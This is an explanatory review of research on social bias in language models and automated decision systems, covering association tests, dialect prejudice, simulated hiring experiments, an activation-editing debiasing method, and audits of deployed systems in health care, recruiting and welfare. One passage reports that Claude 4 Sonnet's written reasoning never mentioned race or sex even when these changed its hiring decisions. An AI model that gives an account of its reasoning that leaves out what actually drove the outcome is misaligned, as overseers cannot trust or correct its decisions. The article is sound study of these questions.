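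To measure how well associations predict decisions, the team had GPT-4 do the association and decision tasks in a single prompt. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If both choices were equally likely at a score of 0, the chance of the discriminatory one would be 73% at a score of 1. Associations measured in OpenAI's embeddings predicted the decisions less well.

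This result is hard to interpret because both tasks were in a single prompt. A language model produces each word from all the text so far, including its own earlier answers. Once GPT-4 had written "Julia" next to "wedding", that answer alone may have led it to assign Julia the wedding workshop. Bai and colleagues combined the tasks so that each association score had a matching decision, as it would with an individual person, but only separate conversations could rule out this effect. They acknowledge that the decisions they asked for mirror the word lists and may therefore resemble real decisions less.

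### Judging people by dialect

A test can also avoid naming any group. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models short texts in African American English and in standard American English. In one set, the paired texts had the same meaning. For example, one text had "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its pair began "I am so happy". The model saw one text at a time and predicted what the speaker was like. A second set of texts also differed in content, as real ones do, and gave similar results.

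Hofmann and colleagues compared the models' adjectives with those that Americans had chosen for African Americans in studies going back to 1933. The models' adjectives for speakers of the dialect matched the 1933 answers best and were, on average, even more negative. For three of the older model families, the top five included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The answers were much more positive when the prompt explicitly named African Americans. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, the strongest adjectives were all positive when the prompt named the group and all negative when only the dialect indicated it. The researchers also tested texts in Appalachian English and texts with added errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results.

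The dialect also affected the models' decisions. Across 84 occupations, the models were slightly less likely to link speakers of African American English with any job. The jobs they linked least with these speakers, such as professor and economist, require a degree, while those they linked most included cook, guard and singer. In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict defendants who spoke the dialect, and chose the death penalty for murder significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English. No court would decide a case on one sentence of text, so these results are better evidence of prejudice than of how often it would change a verdict.

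Developers have since replaced the 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4, but work on other dialects shows that newer models still make such associations. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on Straattaal, the street language of young people in Dutch cities, which borrows words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. Each model assigned 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to one of two names, such as Mohamed and Martijn. The association between Straattaal and the migrant names scored 0.87 in Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.80 in GPT-5.1, but only 0.05 in Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model.

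The gap between open and hidden attitudes did not reappear, however. Naming the language and the groups in the prompt raised the scores by 0.36 on average. Oldenhof and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2025 study of German dialects by Bui and colleagues, in which models judged dialect speakers more harshly when the prompt named the dialect than when it only gave examples. Perhaps developers have trained their models to be careful about race in America but have given little thought to regional German. If so, the contrast Hofmann and colleagues found depends on which prejudices a company has tried to reduce.

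### Scores after reasoning

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the Word Association Test with and without it. They used the 15 stereotypes that had shown a consistent bias in the original study, and repeated each test 50 times. For OpenAI they had to compare two different models, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3. These are some of the scores, with the one after reasoning on the right of each arrow:

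| | GPT-4.1 → o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 stereotypes | 0.41 → 0.13 | 0.59 → 0.18 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.46 → 0.46 |
| "Black" with guilt | 1.00 → 0.09 | 0.98 → 0.16 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Men with careers | 0.99 → 0.23 | 1.00 → 0.03 | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.51 → 0.47 |
| Dark skin with bad things | 1.00 → 0.97 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
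| Old age with bad things | 0.47 → 0.75 | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.87 → 0.10 | 0.93 → 0.93 |

Reasoning greatly lowered the average for OpenAI and Claude but barely lowered it for the other two. Llama's result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because that model has no reasoning mode. Apsel and Jones added "let's think step by step" to its prompt, but they also instructed it to write only the word pairs. It probably never reasoned, which would explain why its two columns are almost identical.

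The averages also exaggerate the improvement somewhat, because reversed stereotypes have negative scores that cancel out the positive scores of ordinary ones. With reasoning, Claude scored −0.25 for associating men with power and −0.72 for associating fat people with bad things, so it now favoured women and fat people. If we ignore the direction of each bias, its average score fell by about half, from 0.61 to 0.32.

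Apsel and Jones suggest that the score on the skin tone test stayed high because the test used the words "light" and "dark", which have many meanings unrelated to people. Their explanation fits what Sun and colleagues found about colours. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the scores that fell most were for stereotypes about guilt and careers, which almost anybody would recognise as prejudice.

A second experiment supports the idea that recognition matters. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral words, but people mostly write about causing damage and restoring peace. Models likewise pair words like "cause" with bad things and words like "restore" with good things, and reasoning made no significant difference to this. Reasoning therefore doesn't suppress learned associations in general. More likely, it gives a model the chance to notice a social stereotype and apply its training. It is uncertain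 whether such a model would also treat people more fairly, and *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against taking neutral-looking answers as proof that a model has no bias.

### Transgender and cisgender patients

Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) combined the word test with a more realistic decision in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta in English and Spanish. The models assigned good and bad words to "transgender" or "cisgender" (not transgender). The words covered eight categories, such as morality and appearance, and came from a list of prejudices compiled with the help of transgender people. In both languages, most scores were positive, meaning that the models assigned the bad words to "transgender" more often. The bias was consistent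 for words about appearance, risk and truthfulness. When asked directly, the models expressed no such preference.

The models then acted as schedulers, giving a single medical appointment to one of two fictional patients, one transgender and one cisgender. They received only each patient's name, age, sex assigned at birth and gender identity. Each of 100 pairs appeared once in each order, so that any tendency to choose the first patient would cancel out.

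The OpenAI and Google models favoured transgender patients for HIV tests, tests for other sexually transmitted infections and mental health appointments. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology, breast care and prostate examinations. The models seem to have relied on associations about who typically needs each service, which a single score for good and bad words can't measure. If the word scores reflected a general hostility, transgender patients should have been at a disadvantage for every service. Such associations can still do harm, for instance if a transgender man who needs a gynaecologist keeps losing his place to women.

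Making the models explain their choices often narrowed the gap in gynaecology and prostate care, but not in sexual health, and sometimes widened it in mental health. When the researchers gave both patients equally urgent symptoms, the preferences shrank but did not disappear. The models had apparently relied on identity partly because they had so little other information.

### Giving people the same task

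A score of 0.8 is hard to judge without knowing how people would score. Oldenhof and colleagues gave a version of the Straattaal test to 40 Dutch speakers, who scored 0.84 on average, about the same as GPT-5.1. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, the participants assigned every word in the stereotyped way. Apparently they had noticed that the list contained two kinds of words and two kinds of names and sorted them deliberately, which the IAT's time pressure is meant to prevent.

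The researchers therefore doubt that the test measures anything "implicit". In a separate group of 83 people, IAT scores correlated only weakly (0.19) with the opinions they gave openly. Across the models and instructions, however, the word test and openly stated ratings correlated at 0.58, which suggests that both draw on the same learned associations. Bai's team had already given the measure its more neutral name in the published version of their paper. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version, called it "LLM Implicit Bias".

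*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) also compares models with people, but without a forced choice. It used a dataset in which people had named three words that came to mind for each of about 12,000 cues, with 100 repetitions per cue. Three models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku, had answered the same cues. The researchers linked each cue to its answers to form a network, then simulated how activation would spread from a starting word. If "doctor" receives more activation from "man" than from "woman", the network associates doctors more with men.

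All four networks contained gender stereotypes, so these don't arise only from making the model choose between two names. The gender stereotypes were strongest in the human network, while the religious biases were stronger in the models and took a different form. "Muslim" had relatively negative connections in the human network and more positive ones in all three models, which may mean that developers had overcorrected. "African" had the most negative connections of any ethnicity in the human network and also had negative connections in every model. The human network was much denser than Haiku's, with 317,344 links against 64,599, which could affect some of the comparisons.

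### Knowing a stereotype and acting on it

A model that pairs Julia with "wedding" may be disposed to treat women differently. Or it may just have learned that many people make this connection, and used it because the task offered no other basis for choosing. A sociologist who studies sexism to fight it could fill in the list the same way. Bai and colleagues partly accept this point, writing that they don't necessarily want a model without any such bias, since it might be unable to recognise stereotypes. *Could you be wrong* (2025) gives a small example of this ability, reporting that after ChatGPT had completed one of Bai's word lists, asking it "Could you be wrong?" was enough to make it point out the bias in its answers.

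The models' answers also change easily with the role they are given. When Oldenhof and colleagues told models to answer as Straattaal speakers, the models rated Straattaal above standard Dutch, the reverse of their usual preference. The answers seem to reflect knowledge of what different groups think more than one fixed attitude.

The dialect results are harder to explain as knowledge of stereotypes alone. The models Hofmann tested were given no list to sort and no second group to compare, yet they still suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of the dialect. Knowledge of a stereotype can also do harm without any settled attitude behind it. If a scheduling program uses a stereotype to choose between two equally urgent patients, one of them loses the appointment because of it, even if the program rejects the stereotype when asked.

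Better experiments could separate the two explanations. Researchers should ask for the decision in a new conversation, so that the model can't copy its own word pairs. They should also give it the facts that ought to decide the matter and let it answer that both people are equally suitable. If identity still affects the outcome, the model is acting on the association. If the effect vanishes, the word score mainly measured knowledge. Researchers could also weaken an association inside the model, as Sun and colleagues did with the reading of "black" and "white", and check whether decisions about people change as well. Sun and colleagues measured only the word pairs.

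So far, evidence of this kind gives limited support to the word test as a predictor of decisions. Symptoms reduced the bias in Hirsch's appointments but did not remove it. In Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames, which kept the two tasks apart, strong associations mostly did not carry over into decisions. That study included Gemini 3.6 Flash. The most recent models in the word tests described here are GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which Oldenhof and colleagues ran with almost no reasoning, so the models' scores may be higher than they would be with reasoning switched on.

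## Sending matched applications to language models

In a matched-application test, researchers send out the same job application more than once and change only the details that signal identity, usually the name. Economists ran these tests on employers for years before anyone tried them on language models, so the models' results can be compared with those of human employers.

### How employers responded

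In the best-known test, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Caliskan's team later took its names from this experiment. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, on a base callback rate of 6.5%.

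Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger test, applying for entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest American companies. They aimed for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. They sent up to eight applications for each job, in pairs with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name, and assigned sex, age and other details at random. They sent 83,643 applications in total. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

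Discrimination varied widely between companies. *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, reports that 23 of the 108 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the racial gap. Employers contacted men and women equally often on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

Later papers quote the racial gap from this experiment as either 2.1 or 1.6 points. The main figure, 2.1, is the average gap after small adjustments for traits such as age, sex and region. Gao and colleagues quote 1.6 and describe it as the gap that remains when comparing applications for the same occupation at the same employer. That explanation seems unlikely, because both applications in a pair went to the same job, so such a control should hardly change the average. The 1.6 figure probably comes from a table in which Kline and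 colleagues let the effect of race vary with other traits. In that table, it is the gap for a reference group of men under 40 with no associate degree and no clubs or pronouns on their résumés. The gap was 1.4 points larger for women, which helps explain why the average is higher. The average of 2.1 is the better number for comparing employers with language models.

This baseline may not be purely human. Most of the companies took applications through outside platforms, and such platforms often advertise automated screening. But the racial gap varied much less between platforms (a standard deviation of 0.6 points) than between companies (1.9 points), so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening software explains why some companies discriminate more. (By these figures, platforms account for about a tenth of the variation. The article prints 0.1%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

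### Fourteen models answer yes or no

Gao and colleagues copied this design as closely as they could. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings from large American companies and invented four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their names. The team showed each model one applicant at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a telephone interview. They set every model to give its most probable answer, and switched off hidden reasoning in those they classed as reasoning models.

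A positive race gap in the table means that the model accepted White names more often, and a positive gender gap means that it accepted men more often. Gaps are in percentage points, and "ns" marks those that are not statistically significant.

| Model | Accepted (race test) | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (ns) | +0.11 (ns) |
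| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (ns) | −0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 (ns) | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (ns) | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (ns) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
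| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by about as much as the employers had. Because it accepted nearly everybody, the gap is easier to see in its rejections. It turned down applicants with Black names roughly a quarter more often than those with White names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names. For two of those nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, the result is no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

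The gender test used 48,048 pairs per model and left out Grok. GPT-3.5-turbo was again the exception, the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by far the most.

Names can affect individual decisions even when the overall gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 pairs, accepting only the applicant with the White name in 1,382 of them and only the applicant with the Black name in 1,421. Since it accepted only 13% of applicants, more than four in ten of its acceptances went to someone whose otherwise identical counterpart it rejected. Some of this may be random variation, because hosted models don't always repeat their answers even at this setting. The same model accepted 45% of applicants in the gender test, with the same prompt, and the paper doesn't explain why that rate was more than three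 times as high.

Gao and colleagues report that models which favour Black names also tend to favour women, and take this as a sign that the same kind of training caused both. The correlation across the 13 models is only about 0.3, and it falls to about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, strongly favoured women but showed no significant racial gap.

### Adding details about the employer

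Some earlier tests of language models had found hardly any bias once the prompt told the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that those prompts were too simple. They tested three commercial and four open models with four anti-bias instructions, the longest of which set out principles of fair hiring. With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

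The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B, even though the anti-bias instructions stayed the same. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over White ones, or women over men.

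Karvonen and Marks removed all the phrases praising diversity that came from Meta's careers page, in case the models were simply following the company's stated wishes. The gaps stayed about the same size. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

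Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried editing the open models from the inside. A language model processes text in a series of stages, called layers, and each layer represents every piece of the text as a vector. The researchers ran short artificial scenarios through the model, some about White people and some about Black people, and averaged the vectors for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u for race, much like the gender direction in word embeddings. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. During hiring decisions, the program then replaces each vector v with

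v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If the scenarios about White people average 3 along the race direction and those about Black people average 1, then b is 2, and the edit sets every vector's component in that direction to 2. The program does the same for gender. Hard debiasing of word embeddings sets this component to zero instead, but zero may be far from any value the model normally produces. When the researchers tried zero, the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers.

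The midpoint edit left gaps that were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. It also worked when the résumé had no name and the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, the models favoured alumni of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory. The researchers had computed the race direction from scenarios unrelated to colleges, so the edit's success here is fairly good evidence that the models were responding to race and not to some other difference between the colleges.

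Unlike with debiased word embeddings, nobody retrains anything after the edit, and the researchers measured the decisions themselves. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest drop in the smaller Gemma 3 model. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the overall acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points, although different people may have been accepted. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who rents a commercial model usually can't use it.

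### Salaries instead of interviews

So far, the newer models seem to favour women, if anyone. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found the opposite when they asked about pay. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, keeping work history, education and skills the same. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary for each version, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Each model did this in two roles, first as an ordinary recruiter working under time pressure and then as a senior expert trained in fairness.

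In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Telling the models to base their estimate on the name alone made the gap larger in eight of the ten. Assigning the role of the fairness-trained expert didn't reliably narrow the gap, and widened it in some cases.

However, these versions differed in more than the name. One résumé belonged to "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the matching one to "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Keita and colleagues chose this wording because people often describe women as warm and men as assertive. As a result, the main experiment can't show whether the models responded to the person's sex or to the description.

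To separate the two, the team took 300 of the résumés and also made crossed versions, with a man's name line (name, title and pronouns) above the female-coded wording and a woman's name line above the male-coded wording. Four models estimated salaries for these, because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 by then. The figures show how much each part raised the estimate, as a percentage of the average for the original female versions:

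| | Male name line, recruiter | Male wording, recruiter | Male name line, senior expert | Male wording, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (ns) | +1.03 | −0.19 (ns) | +1.49 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +0.45 (ns) | +1.51 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +1.99 | +1.68 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +0.47 (ns) | +2.85 |

The two parts add up to the whole gap. For DeepSeek as a recruiter, 1.47 + 1.03 = 2.50, so the name line accounts for 59% of the gap. The other significant shares were 32% for Mistral and 36% for Llama as recruiters, and 54% for Llama as the senior expert. In the remaining four cases, the name line had no clear effect.

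Strictly, only the comparison that changes the name line is a matched-application test, because "technical lead" and "people manager" could describe different jobs, which an employer might pay differently whoever held them. The effect of wording still matters if real résumés and references describe equally able men and women differently, but then part of the unfairness comes from whoever wrote the description.

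The other outputs showed less evidence of bias. The first job on the list was managerial slightly more often for the male versions, by 0.5 to 2.0 points. The lists for male and female versions shared few titles, but in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two lists for the identical résumé overlapped no more than the lists for a man and a woman, so the low overlap is weak evidence of bias. The recommendations described women as warmer and men as more assertive, mostly by repeating words that the researchers had put into the résumés.

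*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models on 120 real, anonymous résumés from 24 fields. Each résumé had a typically male or female name, or a neutral name followed by pronouns. In separate conversations, each model rated how qualified the candidate was, decided whether to hire them and named a salary. Overall, women were about 14% more likely to get the job, and most models also rated them as better qualified. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The gap was under three cents on the dollar across all fields, and the largest in any one field was 11 cents, in Mistral's offers to consultants.

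Neither asking the models for reasons nor adding a statement about diversity and fairness reliably reduced the gaps. Asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. It is hard to say how much either prompt helped, because the paper measures bias as one minus a p-value. A p-value depends on both the size of the gap and the number of résumés, so a tiny difference in a large sample can count as a large bias.

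### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outputs. Gerszberg and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence, since they kept the résumés, names and models the same, and changing only the question turned an advantage for women into a disadvantage. Comparing the other studies points the same way. DeepSeek favoured women by 2.12 points in Gao's interview decisions, but as a recruiter in Keita's experiment it gave a higher salary when the name line was a man's. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, however.

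The models may rely on different patterns from their training to answer the two questions. Web text contains many real salaries, and men earn more on average, so a model that estimates pay may reproduce that gap. A yes-or-no decision about a job candidate looks more like the textbook cases of discrimination that developers train their models to avoid. None of the studies tested this explanation.

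The results also depend on how an application signals gender. GPT-4o-mini favoured women in Gao's test but gave higher salaries to the male versions in Keita's. With the wording held constant, the apparent advantage for men disappears, and the estimate for a man's name line is slightly but not significantly lower. For this model, the two results differed largely because of the added descriptions.

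Prompts can change the result even more. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black names by 0.37 percentage points in Gao's test, and by at least 6 when Karvonen and Marks added Meta's details. The prompt could have widened the gap without making the model much more biased, because a name can only change a decision that is already close. Suppose a model scores applicants out of 100, adds 2 points for a Black name and accepts everyone who reaches 60. The bonus helps only those who would otherwise have scored just below 60. If they make up 3% of applicants, the gap is 3 percentage points. If a stricter prompt raises the cut-off to 75, and 10% of applicants are just below that, the same bonus produces a gap of 10 percentage points.

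For the same reason, a 2-point gap may reflect quite different amounts of bias at acceptance rates of 91% and 24%. Salary estimates avoid the problem, since even a small preference can change them.

### Did later training reverse the bias?

Gao and colleagues suggest that when a model was made explains the direction of its bias. They hypothesize that early models reproduced the prejudice in their training text, that developers then overcorrected when they trained models to behave well, and that better methods have since brought the newest models closer to neutral. They did not test this hypothesis.

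Training for good behaviour seems the likeliest cause of the models' preference for Black candidates. Tests on word embeddings found that web text associates African American names with less pleasant words, so the preference is unlikely to come from the text alone. It appeared in models from several competing companies, and in Karvonen's experiments it persisted even when the company's description no longer mentioned diversity.

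The dates fit less well. Gao's panel has only one model from 2023, so a peculiarity of GPT-3.5-turbo would look like a difference between generations. Gerszberg's study fills part of the gap for gender. Although it appeared in 2026, it grew out of a 2024 master's thesis and covers models from 2023 and early 2024, including Llama 2 and the first Mistral. Most of them already favored women in hiring. Under one of the fairness prompts, Llama 2 13B was up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man. If training reversed the gender bias in hiring, it had done so in some models by 2023.

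The same study includes a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024. With neutral names and pronouns, its hiring rates did not differ significantly by gender under the plain prompt, but adding the statement about diversity made the difference highly significant. The size of the gap can depend on whether the prompt mentions fairness, even within one model, so it is risky to assign each generation of models a single direction of bias.

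The later return to neutrality comes mostly from OpenAI's models, whose race gap went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the panel, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Other tests have not always found that GPT models favour Black applicants. Keita and colleagues cite a study by An and colleagues in which a GPT model rated about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

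The evidence supports the narrower claim that models from 2024 onwards rarely favour White names, and often favour Black ones, when asked for a yes or no on otherwise identical applicants. Training is a plausible cause, but the salary results show that any correction did not extend to every kind of judgement. A direct test would give the same pairs of applications to a base model and to the version its developer trained to behave well, as Sun and colleagues did with word pairs, but none of these four studies did this. If only the trained version favoured Black names, that would largely settle whether training is the cause.

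### What simulated hiring leaves out

In all four experiments, the model judged candidates with less information than a real recruiter would have. Gao's prompts gave the company, job title, location and date of a posting, but no description of the work. Keita's prompts named no vacancy, and Karvonen and Marks mostly left out job descriptions. In Hirsch's appointment experiment, patients' identity mattered less once the models were given their symptoms. A list of required skills might likewise make identity matter less in hiring, but it might not, since details about the employer enlarged the gaps.

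Real applicants differ in more than their names. A woman may have a career break or describe her work less assertively, and either can act as a proxy for sex. Matched applications exclude such differences by design, so they can miss most of the discrimination that occurs through these proxies.

A model's answer also doesn't decide anything by itself. Employers use screening products with their own prompts, filters and cut-offs, and none of these studies tested one. One such product, Workday's, is now the subject of a class action in California. A recruiter may also overrule the program, or follow it when it is biased. The experiment by Kline and colleagues did record what real employers did, but only up to the first contact. They note that it could miss discrimination at later stages or against applicants with other levels of qualification.

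A small average gap can also matter more when more employers use the same program. In Kline's experiment, a Black applicant could improve their odds by applying to companies that discriminated less, and a woman rejected by one company might have an advantage at the next. If most large employers screened with one model and similar prompts, applicants would face the same preference at all of those companies.

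## What studies of systems in use have found

Simulated hiring shows how a model treats invented applicants. Studying what happens to real people requires records from a program in use, which the company or public body running it usually doesn't share. The best-known investigations differ greatly in how much the investigators could see, and therefore in what they could establish.

### A health program that predicted costs

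Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so these systems use commercial software to score patients by risk. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had the data that went into the scores, the scores, and the patients' later outcomes, including bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

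The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score.

The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, about equally well for Black and White patients. But with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients, because they had less access to care. If one patient has bills of $9,000 and another, equally ill, has bills of $7,200 because it is harder for them to see a doctor, a perfect predictor of cost will rank the second as needing less help. The score was roughly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness, so an auditor who checked it only against cost would have found nothing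 wrong.

The researchers ran a simulation to see how the gap affected who got places in the program. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with the sickest Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the software had produced its scores, so better software would probably produce a smaller increase.

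The researchers also trained new models on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. This comparison is about as close as a study of a system in use gets to a controlled experiment, and it was possible only because the team had the inputs and outcomes as well as the scores. With the scores alone, they could have shown that fewer Black patients qualified, but they could not have ruled out that Black patients were healthier.

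The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The study did not measure how many patients became sicker because they did not get the extra help. That number would depend on how effective the help is.

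### Amazon's recruiting tool

Far less is known about the recruiting program that Amazon built and abandoned, although it may be the most cited example of a biased algorithm. Nearly everything public about it comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five unnamed people who knew the project. No outsider has examined the models, the training data or the scores.

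According to people familiar with the project, a team at Amazon began work in 2014 on programs that would rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team built about 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realized that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The program marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

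Amazon changed the program to treat these terms neutrally, but could not be sure it wouldn't find other ways to sort applicants by sex. That worry was reasonable, because many weak clues easily add up to a strong one. The program also often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin reports that its results were almost random by the time Amazon shut it down, so fixing the gender bias would not have made it useful.

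The male majority among the résumés doesn't explain the penalty by itself, though later accounts often blame it. If Amazon had hired one in ten of the men and one in ten of the women, a model trained on those decisions would have had no basis for marking down "women's". The penalty makes sense if recruiters had favoured men, or if the program scored résumés by their resemblance to earlier ones, so that anything rare among those counted against an applicant. Reuters did not report what the labels were, so nobody outside Amazon can tell which happened.

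It is also unclear whether the program kept anyone from being hired. Reuters's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The Reuters report does not include the size of the penalty or the number of women it affected. It is poor evidence of how much harm resulted, though it is decent evidence that a large company's engineers ran into this problem.

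### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam's welfare office had good reason to be careful when it developed Smart Check, a model for selecting benefit applications to investigate. Dutch authorities using an algorithm had recently wrongly accused thousands of families, most from migrant backgrounds, of benefits fraud. The city consulted experts, tested for bias and asked welfare recipients for their views. Its advisory council of recipients and their advocates opposed the project.

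The record is unusually good because the city answered a public records request from the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave them several versions of the model and data on its results for real applicants, according to the copy of their article at the Pulitzer Center. This allowed the journalists to repeat the city's tests and run their own.

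Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The city left out sex, age and nationality, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up, so staff could see how much each feature had contributed to a score.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, leaving out the protected attributes, and then checked which applicants it wrongly flagged. It was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

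The city responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. In a hypothetical example, investigators found problems in 40 of 100 non-Western cases and 30 of 100 Western ones. Counting each of the 40 as 0.81 of a case and each of the 30 as 1.26 cases makes the share of problem cases 35% in both groups, so features that stand in for nationality become less useful for predicting problems. To reweight the data, the developers need to know people's nationality, even though the finished model never uses it. On the test data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often.

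In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias returned in a different direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city had not reported. The city had hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real problems, but Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at choosing them.

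The reason the bias changed direction is uncertain. The correction may have fitted the old cases too closely, or the people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those in the training data. Some of the change may also be due to chance. If 1,600 applicants are split evenly into two groups, and the model wrongly flags a tenth of each group on average, a gap of 3 percentage points can appear by chance. Comparisons based only on applicants who were investigated would be even less certain.

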